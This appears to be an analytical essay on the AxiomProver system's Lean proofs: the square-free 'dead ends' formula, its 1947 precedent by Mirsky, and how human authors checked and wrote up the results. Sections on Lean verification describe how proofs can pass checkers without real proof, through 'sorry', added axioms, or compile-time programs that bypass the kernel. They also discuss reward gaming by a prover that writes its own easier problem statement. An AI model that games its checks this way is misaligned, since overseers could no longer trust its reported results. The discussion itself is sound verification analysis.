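A digit walk keeps adding one digit to the end of a number, and every number in the walk must be square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or the square of any other prime). For example, 2, 21, 210, 2101 is a walk. The walk has to stop if it reaches a dead end, which in base $b$ is a square-free number $N$ such that none of $bN, bN+1, \dots, bN+b-1$ is square-free.

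Dead ends are easy to find in base 2 because there are only two digits to try. The number 22 is square-free, but adding a 0 to the end of its binary form gives 44, which is divisible by 4, and adding a 1 gives 45, which is divisible by 9. The smallest dead end in base 2 is 22, and the next three are 58, 62 and 94.

In base 10, a dead end requires all ten digits to fail. *Walking to Infinity Along Some Number Theory sequences* (Miller, Peng and colleagues, 2020), the preprint of the 2024 paper that inspired the question, gives the example 231546210170694222. A walk starting from the digit 2 can reach this number but cannot continue past it.

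| Digit added to 231546210170694222 | Square that divides the result |
|---|---|
| 0, 4 or 8 | $4 = 2^2$ |
| 6 | $9 = 3^2$ |
| 5 | $25 = 5^2$ |
| 3 | $49 = 7^2$ |
| 1 | $121 = 11^2$ |
| 7 | $169 = 13^2$ |
| 9 | $289 = 17^2$ |
| 2 | $361 = 19^2$ |

### Why the independence model fails

In the independence model of Miller and colleagues, the chance that none of the ten longer numbers is square-free is $(1 - 6/\pi^2)^{10}$, or about $8.6 \times 10^{-5}$. Since $N$ itself must be square-free, the predicted proportion of dead ends is about $5.2 \times 10^{-5}$, or one in 19,000. The true proportion is about $1.3 \times 10^{-9}$, or one in 760 million, so the model's prediction is too high by a factor of about 40,000.

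The error comes from the small squares. A number that isn't square-free is usually divisible by 4, which divides 25% of numbers, or 9, which divides 11%. But the ten longer numbers are consecutive, so 4 can divide at most three of them. When $N$ is square-free, 9 divides exactly one and 25 at most one. That leaves at least five digits for the squares of 7, 11, 13 and larger primes, each of which can block only one digit. Only about 5% of all numbers are divisible by any of these squares. The square of 7 accounts for two of those five percentage points, and it can't block a second digit.

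The 18-digit example leaves exactly five digits to the larger primes. This is possible only if $N$ ends in 2 and the digit before it is even. Checking the possible remainders on division by 4, 9 and 25 shows that about 88% of dead ends have this ending. Adding up all the cases gives $1.317 \times 10^{-9}$, which matches the paper's value.

Miller and colleagues called the model a toy model, and they explained several patterns in the real walks that it misses, such as why 9 is the digit that one can add most often. Dead ends are far rarer than they assumed. This supports their conjecture about infinite walks by making such a walk more plausible, though it doesn't prove that one exists.

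The model becomes less accurate as the run gets longer. Under independence, each extra number that must fail multiplies the probability by about 0.39. Jiang (2026), in *The density of long runs of non-r-free integers*, builds on 1997 work by Geoffrey Grimmett to give a precise estimate for long runs. The probability that $k$ consecutive numbers all fail shrinks roughly like $k^{-0.61k}$, so each extra number reduces it by a larger factor than the last. About 61% of the positions in a long run each need the square of a different prime above $\sqrt{k}$. For a run of ten that would be about six positions, and the example above does use six such squares (25, 49, 121, 169, 289 and 361).

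One random model gives the right answer by treating the primes, rather than neighbouring numbers, as independent. Cellarosi uses a model of this kind in *Density of large holes among power-free lattice points* (2026) and proves that its probabilities agree with the true densities. The exact formula for dead ends is based on the same idea.

### A question without its answer

The problem covered every base $b \ge 2$, so AxiomProver needed a general formula for the proportion of dead ends, $c_{\text{dead}}(b)$. It wrote its formula into the formal statement in `problem.lean`. In the repository notes, Chen and colleagues describe the answer as "computed by AxiomProver".

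AxiomProver found an explicit formula, with finitely many terms for each base, that anyone can evaluate. Lean would also have accepted an answer that defined the constant as "the limiting proportion of dead ends" and proved only that the limit exists, because Lean doesn't check whether an answer is informative.

Finding the formula was still easier than it may sound, because it comes out of the natural way to prove that the proportion exists. Someone who knows how to count square-free numbers would probably try that method first. Fel's formula, by contrast, came years before its proof.

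### The derivation

For any set $S$ of digits, let $C(S)$ be the proportion of whole numbers $N$ such that $N$ is square-free and so is $bN + d$ for every digit $d$ in $S$. The digits outside $S$ may do as they like. To count dead ends, start with all square-free numbers, subtract those that have a square-free extension by a given digit, add back the ones subtracted twice, and so on. This is the principle of inclusion–exclusion, and it gives

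$$c_{\text{dead}}(b) = \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S|} \, C(S),$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of digits and $|S|$ is the number of digits in $S$. There are four sets in base 2 and 1,024 in base 10.

To find $C(S)$, take one prime $p$ at a time. Some remainders of $N$ on division by $p^2$ are forbidden, because they would make $N$ itself or one of the numbers $bN + d$ divisible by $p^2$. Let $\nu_p(S)$ be the number of forbidden remainders. A share $1 - \nu_p(S)/p^2$ of all numbers avoids them. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainder on division by 4 has no bearing on the remainder on division by 9, or by any other prime's square, so the shares multiply:

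$$C(S) = \prod_{p} \left( 1 - \frac{\nu_p(S)}{p^2} \right).$$

The Chinese remainder theorem handles only finitely many primes at once, so the product needs one more step. The theorem covers the primes up to any cut-off $y$. A prime $p$ above $y$ can rule out $N$ only if $p^2$ divides one of at most $|S| + 1$ numbers. In the long run, the primes above $y$ together rule out a share of at most $(|S|+1)/y$ of all $N$, which tends to 0 as $y$ grows.

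In base 2, one can do the whole calculation by hand. For $p = 2$, the digit 0 rules out every even $N$, since $2N$ is then divisible by 4, and the digit 1 rules out nothing, since $2N + 1$ is odd. For every odd prime, the digit 0 adds nothing to the condition on $N$, and the digit 1 rules out one more remainder.

| Set $S$ | Factor for $p = 2$ | Factor for each odd $p$ | $C(S)$ | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
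| No digits | $3/4$ | $1 - 1/p^2$ | 0.6079 | $+$ |
| 0 | $1/2$ | $1 - 1/p^2$ | 0.4053 | $-$ |
| 1 | $3/4$ | $1 - 2/p^2$ | 0.4840 | $-$ |
| 0 and 1 | $1/2$ | $1 - 2/p^2$ | 0.3226 | $+$ |

The total is about 0.041, so roughly one number in 24 is a dead end in base 2. This fits the four dead ends below 100. The independence model would give 0.093.

Base 10 works the same way but has more cases. For $p \ge 7$, the number of forbidden remainders is 1 plus the number of nonzero digits in $S$. The primes 2, 3 and 5 need separate treatment. For example, the digits 0 and 9 forbid the same remainder modulo 9, and the primes 2 and 5 divide 10.

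### What people added

The theorem for all bases was the target of the Lean proof. People then worked out the forbidden remainders for base 10 in an appendix, evaluated the products numerically, and compared the result with the independence model.

They noticed that the part of each product from $p = 7$ onwards depends only on the size of $S$ and whether it contains 0, and wrote that this reduces the 1,024 products to 22. Nine are enough, because that part depends only on the number of nonzero digits in $S$. This number runs from 0 to 9, and the terms with all nine nonzero digits vanish because every remainder modulo 9 is then forbidden. The extra products don't affect the decimal value, but this is another place where the human-written text is a little rougher than the checked theorem.

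### Mirsky's theorem

Kannan Soundararajan, a number theorist at Stanford, told Chen and colleagues about the earlier work after they had posted the first version. They had relied on the 2024 paper for earlier results. They added an update to the repository notes saying that the result "was previously obtained by Mirsky in 1947", left the manuscript online with the correction, and decided not to submit it to a journal.

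Leon Mirsky's paper was a five-page note in the *Quarterly Journal of Mathematics*. He restated its theorem two years later in *On the frequency of pairs of square-free numbers with a given difference*. For fixed, different whole numbers $k_1, \dots, k_s$, the number of $n$ up to $x$ for which $n + k_1, \dots, n + k_s$ are all square-free is $Ax$, with an error not much larger than $x^{2/3}$. He also covered numbers free of cubes or higher powers. The constant $A$ is a product over primes, which Cellarosi and Sinai (2011), in *Ergodic Properties of Square-Free Numbers*, write in nearly the same form as the product for $C(S)$ above. The numerator over $p^2$ is the number of different remainders that the shifts $k_i$ leave when divided by $p^2$.

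This theorem is about shifts, and it doesn't mention digits. Getting from there to dead ends takes a few steps:

- Put $n = bN$. The possible extensions of $N$ are then $n, n+1, \dots, n+b-1$, which are shifts of $n$, except that $n$ has to be a multiple of $b$.
- If $p$ doesn't divide $b$, multiplying by $b$ only rearranges the remainders modulo $p^2$. The factor for $p$ is the one in Mirsky's product, with the digits in $S$ and 0 as the shifts.
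- Finitely many primes divide $b$ (2 and 5 in base 10). For these one counts the forbidden remainders directly.
- Inclusion–exclusion over the sets $S$ finishes the argument.

If the 1947 note contains only the theorem that Mirsky later summarised, it doesn't include the exact formula for dead ends. Saying he "obtained" the formula would then be slightly generous, but number theorists wouldn't count the remaining steps as a new result. Mirsky pointed out in the same 1949 paper that his method also works for pairs such as $q_1 n + k_1$ and $q_2 n + k_2$, the kind of expression that adding a digit produces. According to Jiang, Mirsky also proved in 1949 that there is a definite density of square-free numbers followed by a given number of non-square-free numbers and then another square-free number. Like the definition of a dead end, this requires certain numbers not to be square-free.

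Later work closes the gap completely. Reuss's 2012 paper *Pairs of k-free Numbers, consecutive square-full Numbers* has a theorem for any list of expressions $a_i n + b_i$ in which no two are proportional. $N$ and $10N$ are proportional, but $N$ is square-free whenever $10N$ is, so one can leave out $N$ when $S$ contains the digit 0. Reuss's theorem then gives every $C(S)$ that involves at least two expressions, with the same product over primes, and the remaining ones are classical. *A dynamical point of view on the set of B-free integers* (2013) offers another route by extending Mirsky's theorem to patterns along arithmetic progressions such as the multiples of 10.

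For square-free numbers, the main idea is older than 1947. Mirsky credited S. S. Pillai, who in 1936 found the formula for $n + k_1, \dots, n + k_s$ with an error of at most a constant times $x/\log x$. The 2026 dead-ends paper gives the same limiting proportion but a weaker error bound, $X/\sqrt{\log X}$.

Specialists still knew about Pillai's and Mirsky's results. *On a Diophantine Inequality with Primes Yielding Square-Free Sums with Given Numbers* (2025) recounts both as background. People probably missed the earlier proof because it used different vocabulary. A search for "digit walks" or "dead ends" is unlikely to turn up a 1947 note about an asymptotic formula for $r$-free integers, but someone who works on square-free numbers would recognise the question once it is written in terms of $10N + d$.

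### True but not new

Soundararajan's message didn't affect the validity of the Lean proof, which anyone can still compile. A formal proof shows that a statement follows from the axioms, but Lean can't check whether the literature already contains a proof. A result's absence from Mathlib doesn't show that it is new either, because the library can lack results proved eighty years ago.

The discovery of an earlier proof makes this case weaker evidence of what AxiomProver can do. If the question had been open, the system would have done something that no person had done. Instead, it solved what amounts to a hard exercise with a standard method and wrote the solution in Lean without help. That is still useful evidence, particularly because the answer wasn't in the input. But the formula for $n + k_1, \dots, n + k_s$ appears in many papers, so AxiomProver may have adapted a product from its training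 data, as it may have done with the von Staudt–Clausen theorem. The output files can't show whether it did.

### Did the system search the literature?

The published record doesn't settle whether AxiomProver searched the literature. People gave it no papers to read, and the notes by Chen and colleagues mention no search. Neither does the workflow description Axios printed in May 2026, which goes straight from the problem statement to the Lean translation and the proof. This is weak evidence that it didn't search, since a short description could easily leave out a search tool.

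The k-differentials case is a better clue to whether AxiomProver could look papers up online. It probably couldn't, at least during the phase when Chen and Gendron's 2022 paper was withheld, since withholding the paper would otherwise have achieved little. We can only guess whether the same was true for dead ends.

Even a system with full access to the literature might not have reported Mirsky's theorem. The task was to find and prove a formula and didn't include checking whether it was new. The required output was two Lean files, neither of which has a natural place to note that the problem is old. It was up to the people who chose the problem and then wrote the paper to check for earlier work.

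An AI literature search might not have found the earlier proof. Jiang used Anthropic's Claude to locate literature, among other tasks, for the September 2026 paper on long runs. According to the acknowledgements, a referee pointed out Grimmett's 1997 article, which already contained the leading term of Jiang's main formula.

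## What Lean checked and what people had to check

A Lean file can compile without proving anything, because Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof and gives only a warning. Checking AxiomProver's files therefore means confirming that they contain real proofs, which software can do almost entirely, and that the theorems they prove are the intended ones, which software can do very little to confirm.

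### What the kernel's acceptance depends on

Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom, a statement that it accepts without proof. Users can also add their own axioms. Someone could declare Fel's conjecture an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The kernel would accept the proof because the conjecture follows from that axiom.

The command `#print axioms` exposes both tricks by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those behind its helper lemmas. Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises readers to check that only three standard axioms appear:

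- `propext`: two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when one sorts objects into classes, related objects land in the same class.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

Mathematicians use all three axioms without comment. In the paper on k-differentials, Chen and colleagues report that the proof of the main theorem depends only on these three and contains no `sorry`. The other three papers don't report this check, but anyone with the files can run it.

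A clean list of axioms doesn't guarantee that the kernel checked the proof. Lean lets users write programs that run during compilation, and such a program can add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it through the kernel. The Lean manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones for this purpose and recommends checking them with Comparator, which builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it, and has the kernel check it again outside. At its strictest setting, Comparator uses several independently written kernels, so a bug in one is unlikely to let an invalid proof through.

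### AXLE and its limits

In AXLE (the Axiom Lean Engine), the `verify_proof` tool compares a solution file with a problem file. It rejects the solution if any proof still contains `sorry`, if any axiom is non-standard, or if a theorem differs from the one in the problem file. Definitions must match too. Otherwise, a solution could redefine "gap" so that no semigroup had gaps, which would turn Fel's formula into a different theorem.

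Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) explain in *AXLE* that they left the loophole open to save time. `verify_proof` assumes that the kernel checked everything in Lean's records, and it takes about a second, while Comparator takes a minute and a half. They ran both tools on 1,000 real requests. Comparator ran out of time on 62, and the two tools gave the same result on the other 938.

That is only limited reassurance, because the mistake to worry about is accepting a bad proof, and both tools rejected 880 of the 938, leaving only 58 acceptances to check for it. Finding no errors in 58 cases is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. The true rate is probably much lower, since a bad proof would have to tamper with Lean's records to be accepted, but the experiment alone doesn't show this.

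AXLE is also not a fully independent check on these results. Xin and colleagues list the proofs of Fel's conjecture and the primes theorem among the work that AXLE supported, so the tool Axiom now offers for checking the proofs also helped to produce them. However, AXLE uses Lean's kernel, and outsiders can check the proofs without AXLE. They can compile the files themselves, as Lean users in Nguyễn's thread did within days, or run Comparator on the proof of Fel's conjecture. AXLE became public on 5 March 2026, a month after the papers, according to Axiom (2026).

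### The prover wrote the problem file

Comparator and `verify_proof` both compare a solution with a problem file, so they are useful only if the problem file is right. The Lean Language Reference tells users to write that file in a trusted environment or check by hand that it means what they intended. In the February runs, AxiomProver wrote both the problem file and the solution file. If it had misread a problem, both files could contain the same misreading, and every tool described above would pass them.

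Xin and colleagues warn that a checker that accepted altered theorems during training would teach a model to game its reward. `verify_proof` rejects altered theorems when the problem file comes from someone else, but a system that writes its own problem file could make the theorem easier there. There is no sign that AxiomProver did so in these four cases, but a person has to read the statement to rule it out.

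### Reading the statement on k-differentials

In the July 2026 version of the k-differentials paper, Chen and colleagues include the formal statement and explain it for readers who don't know Lean. The function `countingFunctionN` counts the pairs in $N_k(n)$, and `floorSumF` computes the sum $F_k(a)$.

| Lean code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `let m := (k - 1) / 2` | $m = (k-1)/2$ |
| `Finset.Icc 1 m` | The whole numbers from 1 to $m$ |
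| `m + 1 ≤ p.1 + p.2` | The two numbers in the pair add up to at least $m + 1$ |
| `p.2 % k = (n * p.1) % k` | $b_2$ and $nb_1$ leave the same remainder on division by $k$ |
| `(a * i + m) / k` | $\lfloor (ai + m)/k \rfloor$ |

The last row is correct even though $F_k(a)$ rounds each fraction down and the code has no rounding symbol. All the variables are natural numbers, and Lean's division of natural numbers always rounds down. With $k = 5$ and $a = 2$, the two terms are $4/5$ and $6/5$, which Lean evaluates as 0 and 1, so $F_5(2) = 1$. If the variables were fractions, the same code would give 2. The difference $F_5(2) - F_5(1)$ would then be $3/5$, but the number of pairs is 1.

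The other possible source of error is subtraction. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean evaluates $2 - 5$ as 0 when both are natural numbers. The theorem avoids this by converting $N_k(n)$ and both values of $F_k$ to integers before subtracting. The `: ℤ` in expressions such as `(floorSumF k n : ℤ)` does this conversion.

Because of the conversion, the reader doesn't have to notice that no term of $F_k(a)$ decreases as $a$ grows. Without that fact, natural-number subtraction could hide a difference in parity. For example, when $k = 7$ and $n = 2$, we have $N_7(2) = 0$ and $F_7(2) = F_7(3) = 2$, so the identity reads $0 = 2 - 2$. In natural-number subtraction $1 - 2$ is also $0$, so the equation would still hold if $F_7(3)$ were 1, and it would not determine whether the two sums have the same parity.

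The conjecture covers every integer $n$, but the Lean theorem covers only natural numbers, a small difference that Chen and colleagues don't mention. A person has to extend the result to negative $n$ by noting that $N_k(n)$ depends only on the remainder when $n$ is divided by $k$, so adding a large enough multiple of $k$ makes $n$ positive without changing $N_k(n)$.

They also describe the identity, in passing, as equivalent to the number-theoretic content of the conjecture. That is too strong, because the identity doesn't imply the conjecture without Lemma 2.4.

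Instead of studying the definitions, a reader can test them by evaluating `countingFunctionN 5 1` in Lean, which should give 1. The Python script in the repository can't reveal a mistake in the Lean definitions because it uses separate code to test the identity for small values of $n$.

### Fel's conjecture without syzygies

The paper on Fel's conjecture does not include the formal statement, so readers have to open `problem.lean`, where they have more to check.

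Fel's sums $\mathbb{C}_r(S)$ add up the $r$th powers of the syzygy degrees with alternating signs. Stating this definition literally in Lean would require a general theory of free resolutions, which list the relations, the relations among those relations, and so on. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using the coefficients of the Hilbert numerator $Q_S(z)$ instead.

The numerator contains less information than the full list of syzygy degrees. Suppose that degree 20 occurred once among the relations and once among the relations between relations. The two $z^{20}$ terms in $Q_S(z)$ would have opposite signs and cancel, so nobody could tell from the polynomial that either syzygy existed. But the two syzygies would also contribute $20^r - 20^r = 0$ to Fel's sum, so $K_p(S)$ is the same whether it is computed from the numerator or from the full list.

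The Lean theorem therefore proves Fel's conjecture in full, provided that $Q_S(z)$ is the alternating sum of the powers $z^d$ over the syzygy degrees $d$. The paper cites this standard fact of commutative algebra. Without it, the Lean theorem would still be true, but it would be about the coefficients of a polynomial rather than syzygies.

It is easy to make a mistake when moving between the two definitions. The preprint's definition by coefficients has the correct signs, but its definition by syzygy degrees has every sign reversed. For $\langle 3, 5 \rangle$ the only syzygy degree is 15, so the syzygy definition gives $\mathbb{C}_2 = -225$ and $K_0 = -15/2$, while Fel's formula gives $K_0 = 15/2$. If AxiomProver's formal statement had used the reversed signs, the theorem would have been false and Lean would have rejected every attempted proof.

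The polynomials $T_n$ need a similar check. The paper defines them by the series $A(t)$ instead of Fel's original formula and uses $B(t)$ for the term $T_{p+1}(\delta)$, giving a short argument for each step. If `problem.lean` follows the paper's definitions, people have to check both arguments before concluding that AxiomProver proved Fel's conjecture.

Readers should also check that the statement requires the coin values to have no common factor. If they share one, there are infinitely many gaps, and Lean may evaluate their sum as 0 instead of reporting an error, depending on how the sum is written.

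### Equations are safer than bounds

Fel's formula equates two separately defined quantities, which offers some protection against a bad translation. A mistake on one side would usually break the equality for some semigroup, making the theorem unprovable. The identity for k-differentials has the same advantage.

The primes theorem is a bound, and a mistake in formalizing it can easily weaken it without making it false. Its constant $C_\alpha$ may depend on $\alpha$ but not on $X$. If the formal statement let the constant depend on $X$, the theorem would be trivial, because one could choose a large enough constant for each $X$. In Lean, this depends only on whether the constant is introduced before or after $X$. The paper doesn't print this statement either, so readers have to check the order in `problem.lean`.

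For dead ends, people asked AxiomProver to prove a result with the constant $c_{\text{dead}}(b)$ and an error that becomes negligible compared with $X$. In the paper's theorem, Chen and colleagues add a specific error bound and the claim that the constant is positive. Their written proof covers the error bound but not the claim about the constant. A short argument shows that the constant is positive. The Chinese remainder theorem lets one choose remainders for $N$ that make every longer number divisible by a square, and a positive share of the numbers with those remainders are square-free.

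### What is left for people and referees

The four papers rely on Lean to different extents.

| Result | What Lean checked | What rests on cited literature | What rests on human argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fel's conjecture | The formula for $K_p(S)$, for every semigroup and every $p$ | The link between the Hilbert numerator and syzygy degrees | That the definitions agree with Fel's; the worked examples |
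| k-differentials | The identity $N_k(n) = F_k(n+1) - F_k(n)$ | The lemmas of Eisenstein and of Gauss and Schering; the geometry of Chen and Gendron | Lemma 2.4 and the last step to the conjecture |
| Regular primes | The bound on exceptions and, from a separate run, the constant 10 | The theorems of Herbrand, Leopoldt, and Mazur and Wiles; links to modular forms and K-groups | The deductions about class groups and the other subjects |
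| Dead ends | The formula for the proportion in every base | Nothing beyond textbook facts | The decimal values, the specific error bound and the comparison with the random model |

The primes paper makes one further claim without a Lean proof or a written one. Chen and colleagues remark that a similar theorem holds for generalised Bernoulli numbers, a larger family of sequences, and can be proved with the obvious changes. Experts may well agree, but they would have to work out the changes to be sure.

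Referees have little reason to read 3,500 lines of Lean that the kernel has already checked. They would do better to check the formal statement, which is much shorter, and the last two columns of the table. They can also judge whether a result is new and worth publishing. For example, a referee who knew the literature on square-free numbers might have recognised Mirsky's theorem.

The published versions show some of this work. In the version of the k-differentials paper that prints and explains the formal statement, the authors also thank a referee, but they don't say whether the referee asked for the explanation. In the paper on Fel's conjecture, the authors thank anonymous referees for corrections, but the signs are still reversed in the same version.

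## How people turned the Lean files into papers

All four papers contain the statement that "the human authors wrote this paper (without the use of AI)" after AxiomProver had returned its solution. In the dead-ends paper, Chen and colleagues follow this with a sentence that includes the ungrammatical wording "a Lean files are designed to satisfy a computer kernel". The same wording appears in the paper on Fel's conjecture and in Lau's appendix to *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv*, but not in the other two February papers.

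The declaration is a template that doesn't describe how people wrote each paper. Outsiders have to rely on the authors for that information. Only the paper on regular primes gives a full account of the work.

### From code to explanation

In that account, Chen and colleagues say that writing from Lean files is "not a matter of reformatting". They had to work through the formal script and reconstruct the ideas behind it before they could explain the proof. They say this is hard because Lean requires bookkeeping that a mathematician would skip, and because the system often takes whichever route is most convenient for the library, even if another would be more illuminating.

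The k-differentials files show the first difficulty on a small scale. The formal statement is close to ordinary notation: `(a * i + m) / k` in Lean, for example, is $\lfloor (ai+m)/k \rfloor$ in the paper. The proof is further away. In ordinary language, the step from $n$ to $n+1$ depends on the remark that $i/k$ is less than a half, so no rounded value can go up by more than 1. In `solution.lean`, this step is the job of the helper lemma `floor_term_eq_indicator`. Anyone proving such a step in Lean has to deal with all four kinds of bookkeeping that Chen and colleagues list:

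- Rewrite steps: $(n+1)i$ has to become $ni + i$, so that the old and new terms have a common part.
- Side conditions: $k$ must not be 0. Lean defines division by 0 to give 0, and the usual rules of division then fail.
- Case splits: the terms whose rounded value goes up and the terms whose rounded value stays the same need separate arguments.
- Coercions: the natural numbers have to become integers before one subtracts them.

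A person writing this up can drop nearly all of it and keep the remark that $i/k$ is less than a half. The file doesn't mark that remark as the important one, so someone has to understand the proof well enough to pick it out.

The difference is much larger for regular primes. The paper replaces AxiomProver's long proof about the denominators of the Bernoulli numbers with one sentence and a reference to an exercise in Tom Apostol's textbook on analytic number theory. Chen and colleagues also save work in less visible ways. At the end of the main proof, for example, they enlarge a constant "to absorb the finitely many exceptional primes". A Lean proof that followed the same route would have to produce the larger constant and show that it works.

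### What people rearranged and added

The problem that AxiomProver received covered every base, and so does the Lean theorem. In the dead-ends paper, Chen and colleagues put base 10 first, because it is the familiar case, and prove it in full. For the other bases, they give what they call a sketch of how to adapt the argument. The complete proof for a general base is therefore the one in Lean, and leaving it there makes the paper easier to read.

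They also added material that is unnecessary in a Lean file. They show a walk from 5 to 51 to 519, with the digits that fail along the way, and calculate the proportion of dead ends in bases 2, 3, 5 and 7. The proportion falls from about 4% in base 2 to about three in a million in base 7. The other papers have similar additions, such as worked examples for Fel's conjecture and conclusions about class groups in the paper on regular primes.

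The papers don't give the time spent on writing. For k-differentials, it was at most about a month, because Dawei Chen approached Ono only that long before the first version of the paper. If the discovery phase took only one night, as wal.sh reports, nearly all of that month was left for the formalisation run, understanding the proof and writing it up.

### Judging the system from the papers

People reconstructed the proofs for the papers, so the elegance of the exposition is not direct evidence of how AxiomProver reasoned. For example, the printed proof of Fel's conjecture is short and clean partly because people streamlined it. They also introduced the slips in the text.

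`solution.lean` is better evidence, and the Lean users in Nguyễn's thread examined it. It shows which lemmas the system ended up with, but not which ones the system tried and abandoned, or whether it first sketched the argument in ordinary language. Readers have no Lean file for the main idea about k-differentials.

Mathematicians rewrite AI proofs for reasons that have nothing to do with Lean, too. *Euler characteristics of strata of $k$-differentials* (2026), a paper from outside Axiom on a related subject, began with a proof by ProofCouncil, a workflow in which AI agents take roles such as author and critic. The mathematicians checked the proof and then wrote the paper in their own words. They found the original often too detailed or too dense, with unusual notation. Rewriting it also gave them a chance to understand the reasoning and take it further. (Some of them used a language model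 to polish the final text, which the February authors say they did not do.)

### Who counts as an author

The labels on the three longer author lists overlap. Kenny Lau and Jujian Zhang, two of the five mathematical contributors, are also among the 16 engineering contributors. Readers can't tell from the labels who wrote the text or chose the problem. The paper on k-differentials doesn't use labels. Dawei Chen wrote it with Evan Chen, Lau, Ono and Zhang, and the engineers are named in the acknowledgements.

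The journal version of the paper on Fel's conjecture, by Chen and colleagues, lists only the mathematical contributors as authors. It omits 16 people who were listed in the earlier version, including both principal investigators.

The shorter list follows the usual convention in pure mathematics, where toolmakers don't become authors of theorems that others prove with their tools. Fel used Mathematica to work out $K_4$ to $K_6$, and nobody would expect its programmers to be his coauthors. But Mathematica only did Fel's algebra, whereas AxiomProver found a proof. Anyone who cites the journal article now credits five people who say they wrote the paper but did not find its proof. The longer list at least included the people who built AxiomProver.

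Major journal publishers don't accept AI systems as authors because they require an author to be able to answer for the work, so AxiomProver could hardly have been listed as one in a journal. It is credited instead in the abstracts, the remarks and the sections on method. In the dead-ends paper, Chen and colleagues tell mathematicians with no interest in automated theorem proving that they can "safely ignore" the section about the system. Readers who skip it miss the details of the run, but they still learn from the introduction that people supplied the problem in ordinary language and that AxiomProver found the formula and proved it in Lean.

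### Into the journals

On 26 May 2026, Axios reported that five leading journals had accepted proofs by AxiomProver, each with a human-written article. Axios did not name the journals or the papers. At most three of the five can be February papers, because the authors decided not to submit the one on dead ends.

The paper on Fel's conjecture is in volume 224 of the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*. Ono's university page listed it there by 25 June 2026, less than five months after the preprint, which is quick for a mathematics journal. The editors were already familiar with the subject, since volume 218 contains the paper in which Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono proved Fel's other two conjectures.

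The paper on regular primes has probably been accepted as well. Axiom Math's post about it has a link labelled "Journal" next to the links to the preprint and the code, although the journal's name isn't in the text. The July version of the k-differentials paper includes thanks to a referee, so a journal had reviewed the paper by then but may not have accepted it.

Ono told Axios that, to the company's knowledge, Axiom was the first to bring this combination of a conventional paper and a formal proof "into the journal literature in this explicit way". Journal articles had been combined with machine-checked proofs before. In 2017, Thomas Hales and a large team published a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. People directed that formalisation over many years, and Hales had found the original proof with Samuel Ferguson in the 1990s. Axiom could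 therefore be first only with formal proofs that an AI system had produced from a written statement.

### Later papers

Axiom's mathematicians kept the February arrangement for some months. In a note headed "Division of labor", *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials* (May 2026) states that people wrote the paper without AI, and extends this declaration to the appendix about the system. The note adds that nobody asked AxiomProver to make the conjectures or decide how to organise the paper.

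People had already reversed the order of work for the April paper that includes Lau's appendix. They drafted the paper, including its proofs, and then gave the draft to AxiomProver, which turned the main theorem and its proof into Lean. A reader of that paper is therefore much closer to the source of the argument than a reader of the February papers.

By summer, AI was helping with the prose. *Beyond Mock Modularity* (July 2026) declares that a language model "assisted with exposition", while people wrote and reviewed the paper. For *Local Factors in the BSD Conjecture* (October 2026), people proved all the theorems and wrote the original manuscript, AxiomProver formalised the results, and ChatGPT did the final editing.

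The division of work is least clear in *Ternary polynomial relations and periods of cusp forms* (2026), also from October. The paper describes its writing as a "human–AI collaboration" with AxiomProver that included searching the literature, running numerical experiments, and proposing and rejecting strategies. Its authors set the direction, made the mathematical judgements and take full responsibility for the results. People and the system also developed the Lean proof together, so, unlike in February, neither the text nor the code can be credited to one side alone.

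## What Axiom claimed about autonomy, and how mathematicians responded

Axiom's claims about autonomy mostly concern what happened between the start and the end of a run. Nothing public contradicts them, but outsiders can check only part of them. The Lean users who discussed the results in February 2026 argued about how much the results mattered, but didn't dispute the company's account.

### Two senses of autonomy

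A system is autonomous within a run if nobody helps it between receiving its input files and returning its output files. To be autonomous over a whole research project, it would also have to choose the question, find out whether someone had already answered it, decide what to do after a failure, and explain the result to mathematicians.

Axiom's strongest wording about autonomy is in its 5 February post on Fel's conjecture. Under the label "Zero human involvement (transparency)", Axiom says it gave the system no hints and did not edit its Lean proof. This statement begins with "After kickoff", so it covers only the run, although the label alone sounds like a claim about the whole project. In a scope note directly after it, Axiom calls the post "a case study in a particular workflow" and says it is not making a sweeping claim about automating research.

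In the same note, Axiom says the result is reliable because Lean verified it, so readers don't have to trust the model's explanations. Lean's verification is a good reason to believe the theorem, but it isn't evidence about who wrote the proof, because Lean checks a lemma the same way whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Axiom's post says the system started from the conjecture "together with a small package of formal definitions". "Formal" here almost certainly means precise, not written in Lean, because Axiom also reports that AxiomProver translated the informal statement into Lean, and none of the three input files it lists contains Lean code. The difference matters because if people had written those definitions in Lean, they would have done the part of the formalisation where a mistake is hardest to detect.

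The papers use similar language, and each claim fares differently under the two senses.

| Result | Wording | Within a run | Over the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fel's conjecture | Axiom: "Zero human involvement" | Fits the published files | People chose the conjecture, supplied the formula and wrote the paper |
| k-differentials | Chen and colleagues: "run fully autonomously" | Refers to the Lean run only | People posed the problem and chose which lemma to formalise |
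| Regular primes | Chen and colleagues: "No human assistance was provided" | Refers to the main run; later runs had extra resources | People devised the theorem and drew the conclusions about other subjects |
| Dead ends | Chen and colleagues: formula found "without any further input" | The system found both the formula and the proof | People posed the question and missed the earlier answer |

The claim about k-differentials needs the most care. Chen and colleagues use "fully autonomously" to mean that the system received no feedback, hints or corrections while producing the two Lean files. The more original idea, the link to Jacobi symbols, came from the earlier discovery phase. They write that AxiomProver "autonomously discovered" this link, but they don't say whether it did so in one attempt or after several exchanges.

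In May, Ono told Axios that "in some cases" the system had taken an open research problem and autonomously produced a complete, machine-verified proof in about 24 hours. This is another claim about runs, and "some cases" allows for results such as the one on k-differentials, where Lean checked only part of the argument. OpenAI had just announced that one of its models had solved a geometry problem that Erdős posed in 1946. Ono called this an "exciting development" and described Axiom's work, which pairs readable papers with formal proofs, as "complementary, but different".

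He had spoken more boldly to Wired in February, when he said that AxiomProver had found something in the k-differentials problem that all the humans had missed. This claim of originality is accurate as far as anyone knows, but "all the humans" were only Chen, Gendron and a few people they had talked to.

### What rests on Axiom's word

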